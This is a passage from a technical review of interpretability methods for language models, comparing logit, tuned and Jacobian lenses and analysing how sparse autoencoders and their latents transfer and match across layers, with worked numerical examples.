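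Gurnee and colleagues found this in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also tested whether each lens could recover a concept that the model must work out but that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. They used six sets of prompts and counted a concept as recovered if it appeared among the top k tokens at any layer. The J-lens scored highest on all six.

| Readout | Change before the unembedding | Agreement with the model's next-token prediction | Recovery of intermediate concepts |
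|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | Second through most of the network | Second |
| Tuned lens | Matrix and constant, trained to match the final prediction | Best | Worst |
| J-lens | Matrix of averaged derivatives | Worst through most of the network | Best |

On one prompt, the answer was "red" and an intermediate step was "Mars". The J-lens returned "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successively later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but returned meaningless fragments before 58% of the model's depth. The tuned lens returned "red" from 38% of the depth onwards.

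Because the recovery score counts the best result from any layer, a lens whose output changes with depth gets more chances to name the concept than one that repeats the final answer. The intervention experiments avoid this problem. On prompts that required several reasoning steps, removing the J-lens direction for an intermediate concept changed the model's output about twice as much as removing the logit lens or tuned lens direction. Swapping one concept's direction for another's also changed the final answer more often with the J-lens.

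### How the token directions change with depth

Each lens assigns every token a direction at every layer, so comparing the lenses gives a measure of basis drift. The logit lens uses the same direction at every layer, while the J-lens uses the direction that most increases the token's score, on average, through the rest of the network. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the cosine between the two directions was close to zero in the first third of the layers. It rose to about 0.7 (an angle of about 45 degrees) between 38% and 58% of the model's depth, and approached 1 in the last few layers.

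The rise in the middle layers is evidence that token-promoting directions turn towards their final positions in those layers. The near-zero cosines in the early layers are harder to interpret, because the J-lens directions there all lie in a small subspace and the readouts are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues say that the early layers may contain no content of the kind the lens detects, or may represent it in a form that the averaged Jacobian misses.

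In the same early layers, the tuned lens's directions had a cosine of about 0.9 with those of the logit lens, and almost all of the difference between the two readouts came from the constant b(l). The tuned lens was therefore predicting common tokens more accurately while depending very little on the activation. If the early translators in Pythia 12B behave the same way, low transfer penalties between them are little evidence of whether the basis is stable, because a readout that doesn't depend on its input works equally well at any layer.

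The researchers also used centred kernel alignment to compare J-lens directions between layers. This method checks whether tokens have the same pattern of similarities to one another at two layers. The layers fell into three blocks: roughly the first third of the model, a long middle section and a short final one. Probes won't necessarily transfer within a block, because rotating all the directions together can ruin a transferred probe while leaving the pattern of similarities unchanged.

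A single matrix per layer is also only an approximation, because a model is nonlinear and its Jacobian differs between prompts and positions. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) therefore sorts the activations at each layer into eight clusters and averages the Jacobians within each cluster. If these averages differ a lot, no single change of basis describes how the layer relates to the output.

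### Does the Jacobian lens work on other models?

An independent tester got poor results with the J-lens on GPT-2. In the 12-layer version, the J-lens ranked the model's own top next token lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested. Its median rank was in the thousands at early layers, compared with 43 or better for the logit lens. In the 24-layer version, the tester counted a win for the J-lens at only one of 23 layers, where the two were practically tied (rank 221 for the J-lens and 220 for the logit lens). Fitting the J-lens on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made little difference. Leaving out the first 32 tokens of each sequence improved its average rank at early layers from about 8,300 to 400, still far behind the logit lens.

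This comparison doesn't contradict the Anthropic results, because Gurnee and colleagues also found that the J-lens was the worst of the three at matching the next token. The logit lens is especially hard to beat on GPT-2, because that is the model on which nostalgebraist first found that it worked. The stronger evidence against the J-lens is that, at layer 9 of the smaller model, it was also worse at predicting each of the next five tokens in the text, even though its Jacobians include effects on later positions.

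Tests closer to the original have been more favourable. *The Jacobian lens*, an online tutorial, used the paper's six sets of prompts on an open model, and the J-lens beat the logit lens on all six. On the prompts with typing errors, for example, it scored 0.78 against 0.43, where 1 means a lens always ranked the concept first. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims about the model's internal workspace on Qwen 3.6 27B. The reviewer found the comparison of lenses persuasive and would choose the J-lens over the logit lens in practice, partly because it seems to work with as few as ten prompts.

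The GPT-2 experiments did not test whether the J-lens recovers intermediate concepts, which is its main advantage in larger models. Gurnee and colleagues studied large production models and left open whether small ones have the same internal structure. Running their six sets of prompts on GPT-2 would help show whether the lens fails on GPT-2 or is only bad at predicting the next token.

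## How well does a sparse autoencoder reconstruct activations from other layers?

In the models tested so far, an SAE usually reconstructs activations from a neighbouring layer with a moderate loss and does badly a few layers further away. The loss can be so large that a constant vector would have been a better reconstruction. The usual measure is

explained variance = 1 − (sum of |x − x̂|²) / (sum of |x − x̄|²)

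where x is an activation, x̂ is the SAE's reconstruction, x̄ is the mean activation at the test layer, and the sums run over many tokens. Like R² for probes, it is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and negative for one that is worse than always returning the mean.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) takes an SAE trained at layer 8 of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, and applies it unchanged at five other layers.

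| Test layer | Unexplained variance | Explained variance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.23 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 7 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 8 (native) | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| 9 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 1.38 | −0.38 |

The SAE's performance falls gradually when it is applied to layers before the one it was trained on. It keeps most of its performance one layer later but fails completely two layers later. Some latents were also active on nearly every token, although each should be active on only a few.

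### How the reconstruction goes wrong

The toy SAE from the beginning of the report illustrates the main types of failure. Its four latents have directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (0.6, 0, 0.8), with thresholds of 1, 1, 1 and 2. Each latent's encoder equals its decoder direction. Suppose a feature produces the activation (3, 0, 0) at the training layer. The SAE reconstructs this activation exactly.

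| Change at the test layer | Activation | Active latents | Reconstruction | Error as a share of squared length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (3, 0, 0) | 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 0% |
| Moved mean: add (0, −2, 0) to every activation | (3, −2, 0) | 1 | (3, 0, 0) | 31% |
| Changed norm: divide by 4 | (0.75, 0, 0) | None | (0, 0, 0) | 100% |
| Wrong latents: the feature turns to (0.6, 0, 0.8) | (1.8, 0, 2.4) | 1, 3 and 4 | (3.6, 0, 4.8) | 100% |
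| Outdated direction: the feature turns to (0.8, −0.6, 0) | (2.4, −1.8, 0) | 1 | (2.4, 0, 0) | 36% |

Many SAEs subtract a constant vector before encoding and add it back after decoding. This vector roughly matches the mean of the training layer, so at another layer the reconstruction is centered on the wrong point. The latents can't always correct this, because they can only add positive multiples of their directions. If the mean had moved by (0, 2, 0) instead, the second latent would have been active on every token and the reconstruction would have been exact. Dorrell's always-active latents may have arisen this way. Such a latent can improve the reconstruction even though its activity no longer carries information about the text.

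A changed norm matters because many SAEs, including those of Gemma Scope 2 and of the benchmark *SAEBench* (2025), are calibrated to the scale of their own layer. If the norm is too small, latents that should be active stay below their thresholds, and if it is too large, latents that should be inactive can pass theirs, as in the earlier example with the tripled activation.

How much differences in activation length matter depends on the SAE's activation rule. The toy SAE uses a threshold rule, JumpReLU. TopK instead keeps the k largest encoder values. Ignoring constants, tripling an activation triples every encoder value, so TopK keeps the same latents and the reconstruction triples too. Lawson and colleagues used TopK and also standardised each activation before encoding it, which removes differences in length.

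Neither measure helps when the feature's direction has changed. In the "wrong latents" row, the feature now points exactly along the fourth latent's direction. The first and third latents also respond to it, and the three together write a vector twice as long as the original. In the last row, the encoder still selects the right latent, but the decoder writes the old direction and misses the part of the feature that no longer lies along it.

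### What a rotated direction costs

The loss from an outdated direction has a simple upper limit on performance. Suppose that a feature adds a·u to the activation, where u is a direction of length 1 and a is the feature's strength, measured from its average. The SAE has one latent for this feature, with a decoder direction d of length 1, and the direction cosine between u and d is c. If the latent writes k·a·d, the squared error is

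|a·u − k·a·d|² = a²(1 − 2kc + k²)

The explained share of the feature's variance is therefore 2kc − k². It is highest when k = c, where it equals c².

| Direction cosine | Angle | Explained at the best strength (k = c) | Explained at the original strength (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0° | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 26° | 81% | 80% |
| 0.7 | 46° | 49% | 40% |
| 0.5 | 60° | 25% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 73° | 9% | −40% |

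The explained share turns negative when k is more than twice c, because the latent then adds so much of the wrong direction that the reconstruction would be more accurate without it. An encoder that equals its decoder direction avoids this, since its value for the rotated feature is a·(u·d) = c·a, which is the best strength. But that value is smaller than before and may no longer pass the threshold.

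*Geometric Evolution Maps* found an average cosine of 0.285 between a feature's directions at the two ends of a region. At that cosine, a latent from one end could explain at most 8% of the feature's variance at the other. A probe whose direction had rotated as far could still work well, because it only has to rank examples correctly, while an SAE has to reconstruct the activation vector.

The c² limit applies to a single latent, but an SAE can combine several. If the toy feature turns to (0.6, 0.8, 0), the activation becomes (1.8, 2.4, 0). The first two latents together reconstruct it exactly, although the first alone could explain only 36%. A real dictionary has many more directions to combine, so an SAE can keep a high score at a new layer even when its latents no longer represent the same features. If the SAE uses a threshold rule, an increase in the number of active latents may indicate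 this problem. TopK can hide the change because it fixes the maximum number of active latents.

### Checking what explained variance measures

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives an extreme example of how a change of basis affects an SAE. It compared small transformers with 64-dimensional activations, trained from different random seeds but sharing the same embeddings. An SAE trained on one transformer worked equally well on the others' embeddings, but its explained variance on all their later activations was negative.

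The researchers then fitted one rotation for each point in the network to align the other model's activations with those of the model the SAE was trained on. This brought explained variance back to within 0.025 of the native score. The rotations were large, almost as far from the identity as a random rotation. The SAE had failed because the two models used different bases for nearly the same structure. Applying the same method to two layers of one model would show how much of the transfer loss comes from basis drift. If a rotation didn't restore the score, the later layer would probably contain content that the SAE has no suitable latents for.

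The study also tested the SAE on random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations. The SAE explained 94 to 98% of the noise's variance, far more than it explained in the other models' real activations. In this small model, then, the SAE could score highly on data with no features, as long as the mean and covariance were similar. Good reconstruction at a neighbouring layer may also partly reflect a similar mean and covariance.

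A few activations with very large norms can also determine the measured reconstruction quality. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that fewer than one token in a thousand would have dominated its measure of explained variance. At layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, these tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. The paper excluded tokens whose squared norm was more than 20 times the layer's median. With those tokens excluded, native SAEs recovered over 70% of the squared norm at every layer in every model.

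The bias can go the other way if the SAE reconstructs the long vectors well. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that these vectors can make total unexplained variance look far better than the unexplained variance of the actual content. They are a particular problem for layer transfer because they can appear suddenly, as the extreme dimensions in Pythia 12B do. An SAE trained just before the layer where they appear would not have been trained on them. Reporting scores with and without the longest vectors would show whether a sharp drop between two layers affects most tokens or only a few.

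### The cross-entropy loss score

Reconstruction errors don't all affect the model's predictions equally. To measure their effect, researchers replace the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstructions, run the remaining layers and record the next-token cross-entropy loss. The cross-entropy loss score is

score = (L(zero) − L(SAE)) / (L(zero) − L(model))

where L(model) is the model's normal loss, L(SAE) is the loss with the reconstructions and L(zero) is the loss when every activation at that layer is set to zero. Suppose that L(model) is 3 and L(zero) is 11.

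| Source of the activations | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 3.0 | 1 |
| Native SAE | 3.2 | 0.975 |
| SAE from a neighbouring layer | 4.0 | 0.875 |
| SAE from a distant layer | 9.0 | 0.25 |
| SAE that does more harm than zeros | 12.0 | −0.125 |

The score is lenient because its baseline sets the whole residual stream to zero, which erases everything the earlier layers computed. In this example, the neighbouring layer's SAE scores 0.875 even though it lowers the typical probability of the correct token from about 5% to 2%, which would be serious damage to a language model.

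L(zero) can also differ between layers, so the same score at layers 3 and 10 may correspond to different losses. Comparing SAEs at the same test layer is safer because they share both reference losses.

A good score doesn't show that the SAE has found meaningful features either. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) trained SAEs in which some weights kept their random starting values. These SAEs matched fully trained ones on cross-entropy loss but explained less variance. In one comparison, an SAE with a frozen random decoder explained 27% of the variance, compared with 81% for a fully trained SAE.

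### Twelve SAEs on twelve layers

Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Accelerating Sparse Autoencoder Training via Layer-Wise Transfer Learning in Large Language Models*, trained one JumpReLU SAE for each of the 12 layers of Pythia-160M, on a billion tokens of text. The model's activations have 768 dimensions, and each SAE had 6,144 latents, eight times as many. The researchers then ran every SAE, unchanged, on the activations of every layer and recorded the cross-entropy loss scores in a 12-by-12 transfer matrix.

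Transfer worked best between neighbouring layers, and SAEs reconstructed activations from layers before the one they were trained on better than those from layers after it. The researchers concluded that transfer was partial and might be "not completely reliable for downstream applications".

SAEs transferred much better between some pairs of adjacent layers than others. Between layers 5 and 6 (counting from 0), the transferred SAE scored almost the same as the native one in both directions. An average loss per layer of distance would hide this variation.

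Lawson and colleagues also trained SAEs on single layers and tested each one at every layer. Native SAEs again did best, and results differed sharply between the SAEs trained on layers 4 and 5. This also suggests that transfer depends on which layers are involved as well as how far apart they are.

Ghilardi and colleagues suggested that SAEs transfer between adjacent layers because the layers' activations are separated by small angles and so have a similar basis. Small angles alone are weak evidence of a similar basis, because activations will point in similar directions if they all contain the same large mean vector, whatever else they contain. Lawson and colleagues avoided this problem by subtracting each layer's mean before comparing adjacent layers.

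### Why preceding layers may be easier

The asymmetry may arise because later layers keep most of the earlier content and add more. An SAE trained at layer 6 would then have latents for both the content present at layer 5 and the content layer 6 added, while the layer-5 SAE would have no latents for the new content.

*ReSAE* (2026) fits a linear map with an added constant to predict a later layer's activations from an earlier layer's, then trains the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. This SAE should reconstruct activations from earlier layers poorly, because its training data leaves out the content that the two layers share.

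The same explanation would fit some of the probe results. In BERT, for example, linear maps that recover the input token also transferred better to earlier layers than to later ones. But an SAE has a limited number of latents. If content from early layers makes up a shrinking share of the residual stream, an SAE trained at a much later layer may not use any latents for it, so the advantage should decrease as the two layers get further apart.

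The growth of activation norms could produce the same asymmetry without any difference in content. An SAE moved to an earlier layer receives shorter vectors, so some of its latents stop activating. Apart from any error in the mean, the worst this can do is leave all the variance unexplained. An SAE moved to a later layer receives longer vectors, so extra latents activate and add content that isn't in the original activations, and the resulting error can exceed the total variance.

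Dorrell's results in GPT-2 small suggest that missing latents are only part of the explanation. If the only problem at layer 10 were new content that the layer-8 SAE couldn't represent, the unexplained variance could not exceed 1. It was 1.38, so the SAE must have added errors through a wrong mean, extra latents or outdated directions. At a distance of one layer, the unexplained variance was lower at the later layer (0.25) than at the earlier one (0.30), so SAEs don't always reconstruct preceding layers better than later ones.

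A simple control would help separate the explanations. Before applying the SAE, researchers could subtract the test layer's mean, rescale the activations to the training layer's norm and add the training layer's mean. If the advantage for preceding layers disappeared, the cause would be the mean or the scale; otherwise, a difference in content or directions would be more likely.

### Fine-tuning an SAE from a neighbouring layer

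Even if an SAE transfers poorly to another layer, its weights can be a good starting point for training an SAE on that layer. Ghilardi and colleagues tested this with forward SAEs, which start from the weights of the preceding layer's SAE, and backward SAEs, which start from the weights of the following layer's SAE. They fine-tuned each one on its new layer's activations for up to 500 million tokens, half the number used to train an SAE from scratch.

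They measured the gain with a normalised score:

(fine-tuned score − score before fine-tuning) / (native score − score before fine-tuning)

It is 0 if fine-tuning brings no improvement and 1 if the SAE reaches the native score.

| | After 100 million tokens | After 500 million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Forward, median of 11 layers | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Backward, median of 11 layers | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Forward, lowest (layer 5 to 6) | 0.44 | 0.49 |
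| Backward, lowest (layer 6 to 5) | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| Forward, highest | 1.00 (layer 10 to 11) | 1.01 (layer 10 to 11) |
| Backward, highest | 1.05 (layer 4 to 3) | 1.10 (layer 4 to 3) |

With a tenth of the training data, the fine-tuned SAEs had typically closed about 95% of the gap. The researchers describe the performance of these SAEs as almost equal or even superior to that of SAEs trained from scratch. On this measure, "almost equal" is more accurate, since only 4 of the 22 fine-tuned SAEs scored above 1 after 100 million tokens, and the same number did after 500 million.

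The values for layers 5 and 6 are low because transfer between these layers was nearly perfect before fine-tuning, so there was hardly any gap to close. If the score before fine-tuning were 0.958 and the native score 0.960, an improvement to 0.959 would count as only 0.5.

Averaged over layers, the backward SAEs had better reconstruction scores than the forward ones. The researchers also tested both kinds on three language tasks, including subject-verb agreement. They kept only the most important latents for a task and measured how much of the model's performance remained, then removed those latents and measured how much performance dropped. The forward and backward SAEs performed similarly, and both did better than SAEs trained from scratch. Human annotators found the latents about equally interpretable, but they judged only 32 from each SAE.

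The researchers report that forward and backward transfer reduced the total number of training steps by 42% and 46%. Their detailed calculation gives 25 to 45% for both. Training all 12 SAEs from scratch takes 12 billion tokens. Training six from scratch and fine-tuning the other six on 100 million tokens each takes 6.6 billion, a saving of 45%. With 500 million tokens each, the total is 9 billion and the saving is 25%. This scheme cannot save more than 50%, because half of the SAEs still need full training.

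### What the fine-tuned SAE inherits

Each latent keeps its index during fine-tuning, so the researchers could compare it directly with the latent it started from. They compared the tokens that activated each latent most strongly and the tokens whose predictions it raised or lowered most. These tokens stayed the same for many latents, especially the most interpretable ones. Backward SAEs kept less from the original SAE than forward SAEs did at every layer but one.

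This inheritance makes it easy to follow a feature from layer to layer, but the researchers caution that it could also prevent the SAE from learning features that are new at its own layer. Good reconstruction can't rule this out, because an SAE can combine old directions to approximate new ones.

The problem may be greatest near the end of the model. The researchers compared each fine-tuned SAE's decoder directions with those of an SAE trained from scratch at the same layer. The match declined with depth and dropped sharply for the SAE that started from the final layer's SAE weights and was fine-tuned on the layer before it. They advise caution with transfer involving the last layer. That SAE still closed 98% of the cross-entropy gap, so it had learned to reconstruct its new layer well, but with a noticeably different dictionary from the SAE trained there from scratch.

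### Larger models

Results from a 12-layer model can't establish how far an SAE would transfer in a model with 60 or 80 layers. One layer of Pythia-160M is a twelfth of the network, the same fraction as five layers of a 60-layer model. SAEs in deeper models should work over more layers if basis drift depends on the fraction of the network crossed, but not if each layer changes the basis by a similar amount whatever the model's depth.

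Lawson and colleagues found some support for the more hopeful possibility, since the activations of adjacent layers had higher cosine similarity in larger models. But they compared whole activations, and a high average similarity could hide changes in the smaller components that many latents represent. Ghilardi and colleagues expected the benefits of fine-tuning to grow with model size but did not test this. They also used only one dictionary size and one sparsity penalty.

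Follow-up work has only slightly extended the range of models. In *Efficient Training of Sparse Autoencoders for Large Language Models via Layer Groups*, Ghilardi, Belotti and Molinari (2024) used models up to Pythia-1B (16 layers), but trained each SAE on several layers from the start. They left Gemma, Llama, Qwen and Mistral for future work. Dorrell's 2026 test used GPT-2 small, which has the same number of layers as Pythia-160M.

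*DLM-Scope* (2026) tested transfer between two versions of a larger model, Dream-7B, which generates text by filling in masked tokens. It applied SAEs trained on the base model to the same layers of the instruction-tuned version. They worked about as well as SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version at every tested layer except the deepest. This doesn't show that an SAE would work several layers away in the same model, because instruction tuning may change the activations at a given layer much less than passing through several layers does.

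## Do the decoder directions found at one layer reappear at other layers?

An SAE can fail at another layer because its thresholds, scale or mean are wrong there, even if the SAE trained at that layer learned many of the same directions. Comparing the two SAEs' decoder directions can show whether they match. In published comparisons, researchers have found many close matches between adjacent layers of language models and fewer between distant ones, but the numbers depend heavily on how they define a match.

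### Why latents must be matched first

Latent 500 of the layer-10 SAE and latent 500 of the layer-11 SAE are normally unrelated. An SAE's reconstruction is a sum over its latents, so their order doesn't affect the output or the training loss, and which latent learns which feature depends on the random starting weights. The SAEs that Ghilardi and colleagues fine-tuned from a neighbouring layer's SAE are an exception, because each latent kept its number. Crosscoders also avoid mismatched numbering, because they learn one dictionary for several layers.

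The simplest way to match latents between two separately trained SAEs is to pair each latent in one SAE with the latent in the other whose decoder direction has the highest cosine similarity with its own. Several latents can then share a partner. The Hungarian algorithm instead finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) compared the two methods on independently trained SAEs and found that the vast majority of latents had the same cosine similarity with their partners under both.

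### How good a match arises by chance

A search through thousands of latents will find a somewhat similar direction even if the dictionaries are unrelated. In d dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is roughly normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1/√d. The largest of n draws from a standard normal distribution is about √(2 ln n). The best match among n random directions therefore has a cosine of about

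√(2 ln n / d)

This is a slight overestimate, especially in few dimensions.

| Model | Dimensions (d) | Latents per SAE (n) | Chance level of the best match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | 64 | 512 | 0.44 |
| Pythia-70m | 512 | 4,096 | 0.18 |
| GPT-2 small | 768 | 24,576 | 0.16 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 2,304 | 16,384 | 0.09 |

The number of dimensions matters much more than the number of latents. Ten times as many latents would raise the level for GPT-2 small only from 0.16 to 0.18. Models with few dimensions therefore give misleadingly high matches. About a fifth of random latents in the toy transformer would have a best match above 0.4, compared with almost none in GPT-2 small.

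Real decoder directions aren't random and may be concentrated in a small part of the space. If all 24,576 directions in GPT-2 small lay within 100 dimensions, the chance level would be 0.45. The formula therefore gives a minimum that a match should exceed, but exceeding it doesn't prove that two latents represent the same feature.

### SAE Match

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, introduced SAE Match, a one-to-one method that needs only the SAEs' weights and no text. For JumpReLU SAEs, it works as follows:

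1. Fold each latent's threshold into its weights. Divide the encoder weights e(i) and the offset c(i) by θ(i), multiply the decoder direction d(i) by θ(i), and set the threshold to 1.
2. Compute the squared distance between the folded weights of every latent at layer A and every latent at layer B.
3. Find the permutation, or reordering, of one layer's latents that gives the smallest total squared distance.

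Folding divides each activation by its threshold θ(i) and multiplies its decoder vector by θ(i), so the reconstruction doesn't change. The thresholds in Gemma 2's SAEs grow with the norm of the residual stream, so the folded decoder vectors reflect the scale of the residual stream at their layer.

Suppose two SAEs have two latents each. At layer A, the decoder directions are (1, 0) and (0, 1), with thresholds of 1 and 3. At layer B, they are (0, 1) and (1, 0), with thresholds of 4 and 2.

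| Pairing | Folded vectors at A | Folded vectors at B | Total squared distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original order | (1, 0) and (0, 3) | (0, 4) and (2, 0) | 17 + 13 = 30 |
| Swapped | (1, 0) and (0, 3) | (2, 0) and (0, 4) | 1 + 1 = 2 |

SAE Match chooses the swap, which pairs the latents that have the same direction.

The matching of decoder vectors that minimizes total squared distance also maximizes the total dot product, because reordering the vectors doesn't change their lengths. If the original directions have length 1, the dot product of two folded vectors is their cosine times both thresholds, so folding gives latents with high thresholds more influence on the matching. If all latents in a layer had the same threshold, folding would not change the decoder matching.

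Balagansky and colleagues used both encoder and decoder weights, but found that decoder weights alone worked about as well and encoder weights alone worked poorly. They also found that folding improved the matches. A follow-up by an overlapping team, *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues, 2025), tested several methods on layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B. Folding had almost no effect on the permutation, with one exception involving the encoder offsets, but it did help convert activations from one layer's scale to the other's. Pairing each latent with the one whose decoder direction had the highest cosine similarity, without requiring one-to-one pairs, predicted the later layer's activations better than the permutation did.

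### Using matched latents to skip a layer

To test the matches, Balagansky and colleagues used them in place of one of Gemma 2 2B's layers. They encoded the activation before the layer, reordered the latents with the permutation, and decoded the result with the next SAE's decoder. The rest of the model ran on this reconstruction. They tested this on 100 samples each from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. From layer 10 onwards, the next-token loss rose only slightly on most texts, but it rose more for code at the last layer.

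This result needs to be compared with the baselines, because skipping a layer may do little harm even without matching.

| Method | Does the skipped layer run? | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Native reconstruction | Yes | The later layer's own |
| Matched latents | No | The later layer's own |
| Reconstruction of the earlier activation | No | The earlier layer's own |
| Plain layer skipping | No | None |

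The two middle rows differ only in whether they use the new directions or the old ones. If the directions had drifted and the matching had followed them, the new directions should have done better. But they did worse at earlier layers and only equalled the old directions at later ones. In a separate test at layers 20 and 21, they also gave a higher loss than the old directions. Either the directions barely changed between adjacent layers, or matching errors cancelled the benefit of updating them.

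The separate test varied sparsity, using five SAEs per layer with different average numbers of active latents. With more active latents, the loss fell for every method that used an SAE, but the explained variance of the matched reconstruction peaked at about 70. With fewer, the SAE had too few latents to reconstruct the activation well. With more than 100, the method had to match more latents, and each wrong match added an error. The other methods showed no such peak because they involve no matching.

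Sparsity may also explain part of the poor matching in early layers. A language model compared automatically written descriptions of matched latents and judged almost none to have the same meaning in the first layers. The share began to rise after layer 10. The public SAEs in the study had very uneven sparsity in the first layers, averaging 141 active latents at layer 2 and 59 at layer 3. Choosing SAEs with more similar sparsity improved the explained variance. But from layer 5 to layer 10 the averages were all between 68 and 77, so uneven sparsity can't explain why matching remained poor there. The researchers suggest that early latents may respond to several unrelated things, which would make their descriptions hard to compare.

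They also matched features at layers 10, 12 and 20 with features at all later layers. The matched features gradually became less similar in meaning, but the similarity remained substantial for about five layers. Chaining the permutations between adjacent layers worked adequately over short distances, but over longer distances errors accumulated and the results diverged from those of direct matching.

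### Latents that activate together in adjacent layers

Comparing when latents are active requires no assumptions about their directions. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, ran 10 million tokens through GPT-2 small and the SAEs for its 12 layers. They then calculated the correlation between the activations of every pair of latents in adjacent layers, about six billion pairs in total.

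They counted a latent as passed through if its correlation with a latent in the next layer was at least 0.95. By this standard, more than half of the latents appeared or disappeared at each layer, and the share rose to 80% in later layers. They chose the threshold by reading descriptions of latent pairs and judging whether the two latents in each pair meant the same thing. A lower threshold would have counted more latents as passed through.

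The study found several relationships between latents in different layers.

| Relationship | Example |
|---|---|
| Passed through | A latent for panic had a counterpart at every layer from 0 to 5, with correlations between adjacent layers of 0.96 or more |
| Specialised | A layer-2 latent for "evidence" in any context led to a layer-4 latent for evidence in court |
| Required two earlier latents | A latent for Estonia was active almost only when latents for Baltic places and for place names such as Estonia were both active |
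| Followed from either of two earlier latents | A latent for "Life" was active after one for organisations with "Life" in their names or one for terms such as "Half-Life" |

Specialisation is a problem for one-to-one matching, because it can pair a general latent with only one of its specialised successors. The researchers detected specialisation by measuring how often the earlier latent was active when the later one was. This fraction can be close to 1 even if the correlation between the two latents is low.

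They also checked whether the features behind disappearing latents were still in the residual stream but missing from the next SAE's dictionary. If so, the next SAE's reconstruction error should contain the old decoder direction whenever the old latent was active. They found no evidence of this and concluded that the features probably no longer existed, perhaps because they had split or merged. But the test would miss a feature that had rotated far from its old direction, or one that the next SAE reconstructed by combining other latents.

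When one latent at a time was removed from the model's activations, later latents more strongly correlated with it tended to change more, though the relationship was weak. Correlation is some evidence that one latent contributes to another, but it doesn't prove it. Early results with decoder cosines were not promising, so that measure was dropped.

### Feature-flow graphs

Laptev and colleagues used cosine similarity between decoder directions to trace where latents in Gemma 2 2B come from. They compared each latent of an SAE trained on the residual stream after a layer with the latents of three other SAEs, one each for the residual stream before the layer, the MLP output and the attention output. They inferred the latent's likely origin from its highest cosine similarity with each of the three SAEs.

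| Best match in the earlier residual stream | Best match in the MLP or attention output | Likely origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Passed through from the previous layer |
| High | High | Existed before, and the layer modified it |
| Low | High | New at this layer |
| Low | Low | Cosine gives no explanation |

They checked these categories on text by recording which of a latent's three matches were active on the same token. The most common result was that none were active. The share of latents whose only active match was in the earlier residual stream began to rise at about layer 16. The share whose only active match was in the MLP output fell after layer 18, which suggests that the last layers create fewer new features.

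GPT-2 small showed the opposite trend, with fewer latents passing through in later layers. Using directions instead of activations can't fully explain the difference, because this check on Gemma also used activations. The difference may come from the models or from the criterion, since being active on the same token is a much weaker requirement than a correlation of 0.95.

The researchers also removed matched latents at layers 6, 12 and 18 to see whether this deactivated the later latent. Removing the latent with the highest cosine similarity worked better than removing one chosen at random from the top five. When a latent had active matches in both the residual stream and the layer's own output, removing only one of them had less effect.

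Linking the best matches across successive layers produces a flow graph, which follows a latent through the model. One graph traces a layer-24 latent for particle physics and passes through a latent for particle-physics measurements at layer 7. That layer-7 latent has a cosine similarity of only 0.30 with its best match at layer 6, a latent for experiments to detect dark matter, but 0.82 with an MLP-output latent for datasets.

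The cosine of 0.30 is well above the chance level of 0.09, so the link probably isn't accidental. But a direction with that cosine could explain at most 9% of the later direction's variance. The graph therefore shows a series of related features rather than one direction that reappears at every layer.

### How much mismatch comes from the SAEs?

Two layers' dictionaries can have low similarity even if the model uses exactly the same directions at both. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* showed that two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights learn partly different latents. The match between two such SAEs at one layer is therefore a reasonable upper limit for the match to expect between layers. If 60% of latents match between two SAEs at layer 10, and 50% match between layers 10 and 11, the change of layer accounts for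 only a small part of the mismatch.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) gives a way to apply this control to individual latents. It trains several SAEs that differ only in their random seed and counts how many contain a latent with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to the one being tested. A latent is stable if it reappears in at least 95% of the SAEs. Restricting layer comparisons to stable latents would remove many failures unrelated to depth.

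The control matters most when matches are rare, as they were in Geneformer, a transformer that processes gene activity in single cells. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) trained SAEs on all 18 of Geneformer's layers. Only 2 to 3% of latents had a decoder match at the adjacent layer. Of the 4,608 latents at layer 0, 114 had a match at layer 1, 67 at layer 4, 10 at layer 8, and none beyond layer 11.

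Kendiukhov concludes that the model rebuilds its biological content at every layer. That may be true, but the comparison doesn't include a second SAE trained at the same layer. Each SAE was trained on only a million token positions, so many latents might not have reappeared even in another SAE from the same layer. The steady decline from 114 matches to none is better evidence of basis drift, because training randomness alone should not make matches rarer as the distance between layers grows.

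A one-to-one matching method can also pair latents consistently without finding close matches. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows that matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder weights can select the same partner, the best one available, even when both cosine similarities are only moderate.

### Transitions that decoder cosine misses

In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested how many causal links between latents searching by decoder cosine similarity would find. They looked for triples in which a latent from layer 7 of Pythia-160M and a latent from layer 8's MLP output together predict a latent in the residual stream after layer 8. They then removed the MLP latent's contribution and measured how much the predicted latent changed. They counted a change of at least two of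 the predicted latent's standard deviations as strong.

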